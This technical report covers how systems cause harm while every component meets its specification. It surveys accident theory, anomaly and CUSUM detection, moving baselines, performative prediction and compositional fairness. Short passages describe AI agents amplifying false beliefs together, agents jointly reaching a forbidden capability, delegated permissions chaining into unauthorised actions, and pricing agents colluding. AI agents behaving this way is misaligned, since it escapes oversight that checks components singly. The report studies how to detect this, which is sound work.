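# Detecting systemic harms that arise when every component operates within specification

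## How a system can do harm while every part meets its specification

Engineers usually keep a complicated system safe by specifying what each part must do, testing the part against that specification, and repairing or replacing it when it fails. This works well for many machines, but some harms occur while every part meets its specification. Spacecraft and chemical plants have produced such harms for decades. Software services with millions of users can also produce them, in which case the harm to each person may be too slight for that person to notice.

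In this report, a *component* is a part of a system that somebody specifies and checks separately, such as a valve, a sensor, an AI model, a ranking rule or one company's product. Its *specification* is the written statement of what it must do, which testers check it against. A *fault* is a departure from that specification, such as a valve that sticks or a program that returns the wrong sum. A *within-specification harm* is an injury that a system does to people when none of its components has a fault. Such a harm may show up only as an *aggregate effect*, a change in the outcomes of a whole population that need not be visible in any single case. For example, if a change to a popular app made ten million people each lose a few minutes' sleep a night, no individual's record would look odd.

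### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that ordinary engineering practice confuses reliability with safety. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defined reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A system can therefore meet the requirements written for it and still be unsafe. A chemical plant can turn out its product very reliably while it leaks toxic material into the neighbourhood. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes may have worked as designed, but the situation required more than that.

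A system can also be safe without being reliable. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but operators have averted accidents by doing so when the procedure turned out to be dangerous. Making a system more reliable can also make it less safe. Stronger walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure will be higher and the burst may do more damage.

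Leveson distinguished two kinds of accident. A *component-failure accident* starts when one or more parts break. Engineers usually treat these breakages as random, which lets them estimate how often to expect one and fit spares. In a *component-interaction accident*, every part meets its own requirements, and the loss comes from how the parts interact. Chance plays little role, because the same design in the same circumstances will do the same thing again. Spare parts would not help, because they would behave like the originals.

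Engineers who check parts one at a time assume, usually without stating it, that the properties of the whole can be worked out from those of the parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, give the example of weight, which can be found by adding up the weights of the parts. The assumption holds when the parts work independently, behave the same alone as in place, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. When those conditions fail, the property belongs to the arrangement of the parts rather than to any one part. Engineers call such properties *emergent*, and safety is one of them.

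Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that losses in which every component works as designed are growing in number and importance, mainly because computers now control nearly every system and allow far more complicated designs. Most of the disasters in the paper, however, involved broken parts as well as other problems. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion followed years of deferred maintenance, some alarms and level sensors weren't working, and the design and management were also bad. Leveson's example of a loss with no broken parts is a spacecraft.

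### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it descended towards the surface. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that ran the mission, set up a review board, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable sequence of events through the code almost line by line.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. To screen out stray blips, the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row.

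About 1,500 metres up, the legs swung out from their stowed position, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. In ground tests these signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. When a signal covered two readings, the software stored a touchdown for that leg. The shutdown command stayed locked until the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres, so the stored touchdown had no immediate effect.

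Roughly a minute later the lander reached 40 metres, and the software first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. None was, because the jolt was long over and the sensors were reading correctly. But the stored touchdown signal had not been cleared, and engine shutdown was now enabled, so the software cut the engines. The lander was already falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at 20 or more.

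After the loss, engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister craft, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to have shut down the engines. The fix for the 2001 software was a single line that reset the stored value. This evidence makes the reconstruction likely but cannot confirm it, because the lander sent back no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes that the board thought plausible, including loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design.

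In Leveson's account, no component failed. The noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software responded to it as its requirements specified. But according to the board, the system requirements included a rule that the software should not use the touchdown data until the craft was close to the ground, and engineers left that rule out of the software specification. JPL suggests that the omission may explain why the programmers saw no need to clear the stored value, and why nobody tested for the problem. The software met the specification that the programmers and testers were working from, but it violated the system requirements. Whether that counts as a fault depends on which document is used to judge it.

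A leg test on 16 June 1997 had already shown the false signal. But when the programmers went through the touchdown code together two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had given a gloomier account of such accidents, prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory. Perrow argued that a system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, which he called "normal". Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly alters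 the state of others, which leaves little time to intervene. In Perrow's view, adding safety devices only adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

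Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but reject his conclusion. His accidents begin with independent failures that combine in unexpected ways, so his theory explains little about components that work properly but interact badly. In their view, it is also too pessimistic, because the only remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, or adding backups. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, work in separate sectors with carefully limited handovers, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Designers can also sometimes protect people without predicting the cause of an accident. A ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis similarly starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Detection can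 work this way too, since an observer can watch for a loss without knowing beforehand which interaction will cause it.

### Four routes to harm

Harms spread thinly over a population are harder to notice than a spacecraft crash, and they arise in more ways than the lander's did. Many involve an *optimising system*, which keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise a measured score. The score is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want, as clicks stand in for interest. Most systemic harms arise in one of four ways: unsafe interaction, the accumulation of small effects, many decisions that depend on one shared signal or model, and optimisation that shifts harm to things nobody measures.

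The lander failed through unsafe interaction, which can also happen without advanced technology. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Ferries then arrived in port full of cars that nobody could start, because the crossing had triggered the device. Researchers worry that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could cause harm in a similar way even if a developer has established that each one is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as people intend. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes how agents that would never spread misinformation on their own could still amplify a false belief by passing it around. The experimental evidence so far is suggestive. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gathers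 several studies in which groups of agents went wrong, but concedes that none of them showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand.

Small effects can also accumulate until they cause serious harm. Großmann gives the example of a public body that takes in comments, applications and filings. AI makes each one so easy to produce that permissible submissions could together overwhelm an office built to handle what people write by hand. Antibiotic resistance, which Leveson mentions among the newer hazards, is similar. Years of overuse have given rise to resistant microbes, though no single prescription makes a visible difference.

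When many decisions rest on one signal, an error in that signal pushes them all in the same direction. The errors of a hundred doctors with different blind spots partly cancel out, but an error in a score they all consult does not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allocated extra care in the United States by using healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because far less money is spent on them for equivalent conditions. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it because the proxy hid the problem.

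Optimisation can also harm things that nobody measures. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, point to Waze, a navigation app that critics accuse of routing drivers down streets unfit for heavy traffic, and that has no explicit way of hearing from residents who do not use it. Some residents still influenced the app by reporting road closures and jams on their own streets so that it would send drivers elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that in their model, an optimiser whose score omits some of the things people value will drive those things to their minimum if it settles down at all.

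Harm in real cases often arises in more than one way. In predictive policing, software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send even more officers. Großmann cites a 2018 analysis by Ensign and colleagues, which found that this feedback loop can keep escalating even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. The database then gives a false picture of crime across the city even though every entry is correct.

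### The objection that the specification was wrong

A sceptical engineer may reply that there was a fault in the specification. The lander might have survived if someone had written "ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres" in the right document.

Faulty specifications do explain many of these harms, and Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. But "the specification was wrong" is too easy as a general explanation, because one can say it of every accident. Großmann makes a similar point about intent: unless people settle what they intended before the outcome is known, they can call almost any harmful result unintended afterwards. Every specification leaves things out, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an omission is dangerous only in some tasks and settings. One has to show that the written criterion would favour behaviour that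 breaks the intended requirement. In the rental car case, the rental company had a specification for its device and the ferry operator presumably had its own procedures, but nobody was responsible for a joint document covering both. Some omissions are also intentional. Overdorf and colleagues note that a company may have no incentive to count the harm its service does to outsiders, in which case it can be satisfied with a specification that is bad for the public.

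Even if the objection is right in every case, it does little to help anyone detect the harm. A monitor, whether a person or a program, can check a component only against the specification that somebody actually wrote. Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that they built the system right, from *validation*, checking that they built the right system, but Kroll and colleagues argue that neither generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use. On Mars Polar Lander, according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software specification nor any of the test plans required a check that the software could withstand brief false signals. The lander did check, at 40 metres, for a sensor stuck in the "on" position. That check worked as specified, and it passed the sensor whose false signal was about to shut down the engines.

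## How fault detection works and why it misses these harms

Most monitoring of a working system looks for unusual behaviour. Software compares each card payment, login attempt or engine vibration with a record of earlier ones, and raises an alarm when a new one differs too much from them. Engineers call this *anomaly detection*, and they call the record or model of ordinary behaviour the *baseline*. The approach suits faults, because a part that breaks usually starts to behave differently, but it is poorly suited to within-specification harms. The components may go on behaving as they always have, while the change in people's lives is slow, thinly spread or missing from the logs.

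### From a baseline to an alarm

In nearly all methods, an analyst fits a statistical model to observations from a period of normal operation. The model then gives each new observation a score, which is high if the observation would be improbable under normal conditions. Any score above a threshold chosen by the analyst raises an alarm.

*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) gives the example of an instrument measuring a quantity whose true value is 100, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of readings fall between 98 and 102. A reading of 103 or more occurs 0.13% of the time and could still be noise. A reading of 105 or more should occur less than once in three million measurements, so something is probably wrong. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the errors. If they followed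 a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, a reading of 105 or more would occur over a thousand times as often.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the general idea formally. Let p(x) be the probability density of an observation x under normal behaviour. The anomalies are then the set

A = {x : p(x) ≤ τ}

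where the threshold τ is low enough that normal observations rarely fall into A. Some will, and their share of all normal observations is the false-alarm rate, α. A monitor that takes a reading every minute with α = 0.001 will raise about ten false alarms a week. A higher α lets fewer real anomalies slip through, but gives the staff more false alarms to investigate.

This definition does not refer to harm. Ruff and colleagues point out that a patient who survives cancer for an unusually long time is an anomaly, even though the outcome is good. An injury that happens to everybody every day has a high p(x), so it counts as normal. In *Anomaly Detection in Business Process Runtime Behavior*, Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma (2017) reviewed 35 papers on monitoring business processes. They note that methods without labelled examples typically assume bad behaviour is much rarer than good, and perform far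 worse when that assumption is wrong.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A *point anomaly* is odd by itself, like a payment ten times the usual size. A *contextual anomaly* is odd only in its setting. A mean daily temperature below freezing would be strange in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica. A *collective anomaly* is a group of observations that is odd as a whole, though each may look normal. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a faulty sensor that stops updating for a while. Each reading is possible by itself, but a run of identical readings suggests a fault.

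An aggregate effect, if it is an anomaly at all, is a collective one. Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma found that most of the tools they reviewed look for point anomalies. They judge collective anomalies substantially harder to find because the software has to correlate many records. Foorthuis (2021) explains in *A Typology of Data Anomalies* that the records also need something to link them, such as a time, a place or an identity. For example, if a company never records which of its users attend the same school, no algorithm can tell from its logs that one school is doing badly.

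### Adding up small deviations

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a good tool for detecting changes over time. The simpler Shewhart chart tests each observation separately and raises an alarm when one lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. A CUSUM keeps a running total of deviations, so many small ones in the same direction add up.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets out the rule. The analyst first converts each reading x into its distance from a reference mean μ₀, counted in standard deviations: y = (x − μ₀)/σ₀. The running total after reading number i is

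Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

and the alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h. The slack, k, comes off every reading so that ordinary noise does not pile up, and the total never falls below zero. Analysts generally set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect quickly. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chapter gives these average numbers of observations before an alarm:

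| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so many analysts run both. In a simulated example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a CUSUM detected a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after 60 samples. That would take two months with daily readings, or one second with 60 readings a second.

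Statisticians can therefore detect small, persistent changes in a series of numbers, but they need the right series and a fixed reference mean.

### How detecting harm differs from detecting faults

A monitor for harm differs from a monitor for faults in five ways.

| | Fault detection | Harm detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | How the system usually behaves | What outcomes people find acceptable |
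| Unit | An event | The distribution of outcomes in a population |
| Variable logged | The component's output | Something in people's lives, such as their health |
| Baseline | Fixed | Liable to move because of the system |
| Inference | Something deviated | The system caused the difference |

The choice of reference matters most where the harm is old. When the American healthcare model that Kroll and colleagues describe underestimated Black patients' needs, its outputs matched the historical pattern of spending, so a comparison with history would have shown nothing unusual. To detect the harm, somebody had to decide that sicker patients ought to get more help and then compare outcomes with that standard.

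A harm can be invisible in every single record and obvious in the average, so detecting it depends on the unit examined. Suppose an app shortens the sleep of ten million people by five minutes a night each, and one person's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour. The loss is only a twelfth of that standard deviation, too small to see in a single night's record. But if people's nights vary independently, chance moves the average over ten million people by only about a second. Holidays and hot weather would move it much more, but a lasting drop of five minutes should still stand out to anyone who had the figures.

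Usually nobody has the measurements needed to detect these harms, and changing a threshold can't make up for missing data. A company logs clicks, errors and response times because its software produces them anyway, but the software doesn't record how users sleep. Some of the people affected, like the residents of the streets where Waze sent drivers, may not even be users.

Finally, an alarm shows only that something changed. A mechanic can then look for the broken part, but a within-specification harm has none. Worse sleep, for example, could be due to the app or to a heatwave. To attribute the change to the app, an investigator needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without it. Randomised experiments can supply this estimate.

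### How a system changes its own baseline

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because people would act on a published forecast and change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a machine-learning paper on the same problem, calls a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

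Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D, but in performative prediction the distribution depends on the model. D(θ) is the distribution that results when people make decisions using a model with parameters θ. The relevant error is the model's average error on D(θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. But the people running the model generally don't know how D(θ) varies with θ, because they observe it only for models they have used.

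They do notice that the data keep shifting, and they usually respond by retraining the model on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges on a *performatively stable* model, one that best fits the data it brings about, if the error function is suitably smooth and curved and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle, as in one of their toy cases, where the model flips between 0 and 1 forever.

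Their paper includes a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and applying the example to lending shows why stability is a problem for monitoring. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers would default if the bank used no model. (The rate is unrealistically high, but in this toy model only predictions above 50% raise defaults.) Each percentage point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the group's default rate. A model trained on the old records predicts 70%, and once the bank acts on that prediction, the rate rises to 74%. The bank retrains, the model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both converge on 75%. The model then passes every accuracy check, so the checks don't flag the five percentage points that its predictions added to the default rate.

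*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. It also distinguishes *learning*, in which a model reduces its error by fitting the population better, from *steering*, in which it does so by pushing the population towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In the coin example, the model with the lowest performative risk is not the stable one. It predicts about 83% and drives the default rate up to about 77%, since an outcome with a 77% rate is easier to predict than one with a 75% rate. A system that adjusted its predictions to minimise its error after deployment would therefore make the borrowers worse off than plain retraining does. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that one can always make accurate predictions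 of social events efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. These predictions are often undesirable, though.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a more realistic example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy helped these patients most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

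Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 50% of them survive, compared with 70% of the other patients. If the patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, their survival rate falls to 30%. One in ten of all patients then dies because treatment was withheld, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so a monitor tracking the model's accuracy would record an improvement.

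The same rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and then used the model to start treating patients with good prospects, their survival would rise, and so would the AUC. van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. They show that telling harm from benefit in this setting requires knowing whether the predicted outcome is a good one, what the old treatment policy was, and which way the AUC moved. An accuracy log contains only the change in AUC. Real hospitals will be more complicated, but the researchers' simulations produced harmful models with a higher AUC without needing extreme treatment effects.

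They also found that if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start to act on it, acting on it has not changed the outcomes. A mismatch just after launch can therefore be a sign that the system has changed outcomes. In the loan example, the bank could have seen this mismatch briefly, when the model predicted 70% and the actual rate was 74%, but retraining erased it. An organisation that kept the original model's predictions could keep making the comparison, although it would still have to rule out other causes, such as a recession.

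Some performative predictions are easier to catch because they are self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions a forecast of the fastest driving route, which goes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road jams. The error shows up straight away. Self-fulfilling predictions produce no such error, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors will tend to miss them.

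### A slow drift against a moving baseline

Analysts can also move a baseline deliberately. Populations change with the seasons and with fashion, so a fixed baseline eventually goes out of date and causes many false alarms. Many monitors therefore compare each new reading with a recent average. This detects sudden changes but can miss a slow drift, because the average drifts too.

A monitor might track a weekly measure of how badly a population sleeps, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and compare each week with the average of the previous 12. After a new service launches, the measure starts to rise by 0.1 a week. The previous 12 weeks are on average 6.5 weeks old, so the expected gap is 6.5 × 0.1 = 0.65, about a third of a standard deviation, and it stays there for as long as the drift continues. An alarm set at three standard deviations requires a gap of 6. Chance alone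 would set it off about once in 370 weeks, and the drift raises that to roughly once in 240, so an analyst would have no reason to think an alarm was anything but noise. After three years the measure has risen by 15.6, nearly eight standard deviations.

Now suppose the reference is fixed at 100, the mean before the launch, and the detector is a CUSUM with a slack of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. Without noise, its total stays at zero for the first ten weeks, because the rise is no bigger than the slack. The total then grows by 0.05 standard deviations in week 11, 0.10 in week 12, 0.15 in week 13 and so on. It passes the threshold in week 24, when the measure has risen by only 2.4. Noise would move the date somewhat.

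Most of the gain comes from the fixed reference. A plain three-sigma alarm with the same reference would be slower, but the drift would still reach that alarm's limit of 106 in week 60. A CUSUM run against the 12-week average would be useless because the weekly gap of a third of a standard deviation is smaller than the slack, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

Public health agencies use moving baselines of this kind. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes the Early Aberration Reporting System, which helps them find outbreaks when they have little past data. One version, C1, raises an alarm if a week's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven weeks, with the standard deviation calculated from those same weeks. If cases rise steadily from 1 to 7 over seven weeks, the mean is 4 and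 the standard deviation is 2.16, so the next week's count of 8 is only 1.85 standard deviations above the mean. That figure would be the same if cases rose by a thousand a week, because a steeper rise also increases the standard deviation. C1 can detect a sudden jump, which is what an outbreak usually looks like, but leaving noise aside, it cannot detect a steady rise of any size.

In epidemiology, the start of an outbreak can contaminate the baseline. One remedy is to leave a gap, called a guard band, between the baseline period and the weeks under test. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks* used a four-week guard band for a pig virus that takes two or three weeks to spread through a farm. In the sleep example, four weeks would widen the gap from 0.65 to 1.05, still barely half a standard deviation. A guard band has to be long compared with the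 time the harm takes to develop, so detecting a harm that builds up over years requires keeping old records and comparing new data with them.

Even a CUSUM with a fixed reference can miss a harm. If the analyst starts recording three years after the launch, when the measure has already levelled off at 115.6, the reference mean is 115.6 and the deviations average zero. Ruff and colleagues describe the industrial equivalent, a machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers were collecting the data that defined "normal". The CUSUM will also miss the harm if the company logs the app's response time instead of its users' sleep, because it will add up only deviations in response time. It will give a false alarm about once in 465 readings and no other alarms, however badly people sleep.

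### When collective anomaly detection is enough

An aggregate harm that changes a population from a healthy earlier state is, by definition, a collective anomaly. Ten million slightly short nights, for example, would be extremely improbable under the joint distribution of everyone's sleep before the launch. A specialist might therefore object that these harms don't call for a new kind of monitoring. But the definition leaves out harms that were there from the start, and detecting the others requires that somebody has logged the right variable, kept the old baseline and grouped the records in a way that shows the change.

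The method can succeed where people have done that work. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes how a unit at Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts on deaths in English hospitals since 2007. The charts cover 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, deprivation and other factors, and the chart adds up the differences between actual and predicted deaths. In the three months up to an alert, the average patient group that triggered one had 3.8 deaths a month, while the model predicted 2.0. Doctors on a busy ward could easily attribute two extra deaths a month to bad luck. Soon after it began, the system played a critical part in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital,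 which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

This monitor meets most of the conditions for detecting harm. Death is an outcome in people's lives that nearly everyone agrees is bad, and hospitals have to record it. The expected figure comes from patients' characteristics, so a hospital's standard doesn't become more lenient when its own results get worse. When an alert arrives, the hospital can examine its case notes, and the national regulator usually asks for evidence that it has done so.

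Cause remains hard to establish. The unit set its thresholds so that each chart had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, which across more than 16,000 charts still produces about 17 false alarms annually. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance may account for up to 19% of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. The risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody intervenes. The comparison with other hospitals could also miss a decline in care that happened everywhere at once, because the expected figure is fitted to national records and would rise with the decline whenever the unit updated the model.

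The charts also depend on someone deciding what to count. The designers could decide this because an earlier scandal, over children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, had shown them what to look for, and the system grew out of analyses for the public inquiry. It counts deaths in hospital, so it would not detect a change in treatment that left patients alive but in more pain.

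## Proofs, simulations and laboratory demonstrations

Researchers can sometimes find a within-specification harm before it injures anyone, whereas the designers of the English hospital charts had a scandal to guide them. Researchers can prove that the harm is possible, simulate it on a computer, or produce a small version of it in a laboratory.

### The lending counterexample

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) refutes the assumption that a system is safe if all its components pass their checks, using a counterexample from consumer credit. All three researchers work at the AI lab of Santander, a Spanish bank.

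In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has "thin files", meaning sparse credit histories, so lenders can estimate its members' creditworthiness less precisely. Each lender is cautious and computes

score = estimate − λ × s

where s is the uncertainty for the applicant's group and λ is the weight the lender gives to uncertainty. It approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. (The paper also adds random noise to the scores, which does not affect the argument.)

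With a weight of 0.3, and an uncertainty of 0.30 for people with full files and 0.65 for people with thin ones, the penalties are 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If the threshold is 0.4 and an applicant from each group has an estimate of 0.5, the one with the full file scores 0.41 and gets the loan, while the one with the thin file scores 0.305 and doesn't.

The lender's compliance check compares applicants with the same score and circumstances, and requires that they get the same decision. They always do, so every decision passes. The check never compares the two applicants above, because the penalty has already given them different scores. If estimates in both groups follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lender approves 52% of people with full files and 32% of those with thin ones.

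A stricter check that compared approval rates at a single lender would have caught the 20-point gap, so the proof does not depend on several lenders interacting. Having many lenders still matters to applicants, because someone with a thin file who is refused by one lender will face a similar penalty at the next.

The assumption of unequal uncertainty is realistic. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US mortgage lending, estimated that credit scores are substantially less precise for low-income and minority applicants. The study also estimated that these applicants have a higher average risk of default, which makes the assumption of equal creditworthiness less realistic. An investigator with real data would have to separate the effect of the penalty from that of actual differences in risk.

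### Harms that need two components

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that combining components that are each fair can produce an unfair result. Under its definition of fairness, people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances of a given outcome. Two advertisers can each satisfy this definition and still produce an unfair result when they compete for the same space on a web page.

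Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A shop selling household goods bids for one person 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, because the first is much more likely to buy. The shop wins whenever both bid. The likely shopper then sees the job advertisement only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, while the other person sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. This gap arises even though the employer treated them identically and the shop had a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

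Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with nearly any pair of tasks, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between competing bids. They also found a simple remedy, in which the platform picks an advertiser at random and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people in the example would see the job advertisement 25% of the time. However, the space stays empty more often under this remedy.

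Their work also shows how a check on outcomes can miss a harm. An employer might confirm that its advertisement reaches men and women equally, and each racial group equally, but fail to notice that it rarely reaches parents because other advertisers outbid the employer for them. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result about AI agents that can reach a forbidden capability together but not alone. Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is old.

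De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use the term *non-compositionality* for any case where local guarantees fail to add up to a guarantee for the whole. They distinguish six types, which leave different traces.

| Type | Example | Where it might show up |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Consistent decisions add up to unequal approval rates | Differences between groups |
| Interaction-induced | Pricing agents adapt to each other and end up colluding | Prices and timing that move together |
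| Shared environment | Agents that never communicate all react to one signal | Correlated decisions or exposures |
| Cross-agent information | Private data leaks through a shared memory | Logs of what agents read and write |
| Control-plane | Valid permissions link up into an action nobody authorised | The chain of delegated tasks |
| Accountability | Nobody can explain or answer for the joint result | Missing records of who decided what |

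### The credit simulation

The gap in the lending counterexample is fixed. To show how a gap could grow, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 lending components over 400 steps, in 20 runs with different random seeds. The uncertainties for the two groups were again 0.30 and 0.65. The components' penalty weights started at around 0.3, and the components adjusted them in response to a shared signal about losses on the whole loan portfolio.

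The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, averaged over the runs, and no component ever failed its local check. This growth is less surprising given that the researchers specified adjustments averaging +0.012 per step. At that rate, a weight of 0.3 doubles in 25 steps, and a heavier penalty hurts people with thin files more than others. The simulation shows that a gap can grow large while every component passes its local checks. The 0.41 figure reflects the chosen settings and should not be used to estimate gaps in real lending.

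In a second version, a monitor tracked the gap itself. Whenever the gap exceeded 0.05, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052. But the monitor had direct access to the true gap, and the simulation left out the difficulties a bank would face, such as delays, unreliable records of who belongs to which group, and the cost of lost business.

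### The M₂ statistic

Regulators or managers may not know in advance which outcome to watch. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore propose a more general statistic, which compares the mix of decisions that a population of components is making with the mix that the institution expects:

M₂ = 1 − D(P, Q) / log 2

Here P is the observed distribution of decisions and Q is the expected one. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average, R = (P + Q)/2:

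D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/R) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/R)

The sums run over the decision categories, and the logarithms are natural. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they have no category in common, so M₂ ranges from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no overlap.

Suppose a bank expects to approve 50% of applications, refer 30% to a member of staff and refuse 20%. If it instead approves 30%, refers 50% and refuses 20%, M₂ falls to 0.96. With 400 decisions per reading, chance alone would typically cause a much smaller drop, to about 0.999.

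The researchers compared M₂ with a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. In their simulated episodes, components chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. When the components drifted, they spent the first 70 steps changing how often they chose each of the seven permitted actions. Prohibited actions became more common only after that, and a violation occurred when they exceeded 10% of the total. Both monitors were tuned to give false alarms in no more than 5% of normal episodes. M₂ raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the monitor that counted prohibited actions.

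This result depended largely on the scenario, which included 70 steps during which only M₂ could detect a change, so M₂ raised the alarm earlier. The paper acknowledges that the researchers built the scenario specifically for this test and that both monitors eventually caught every drift. If no visible change in the pattern of permitted actions precedes a harm, M₂ gives no earlier warning than the other monitor.

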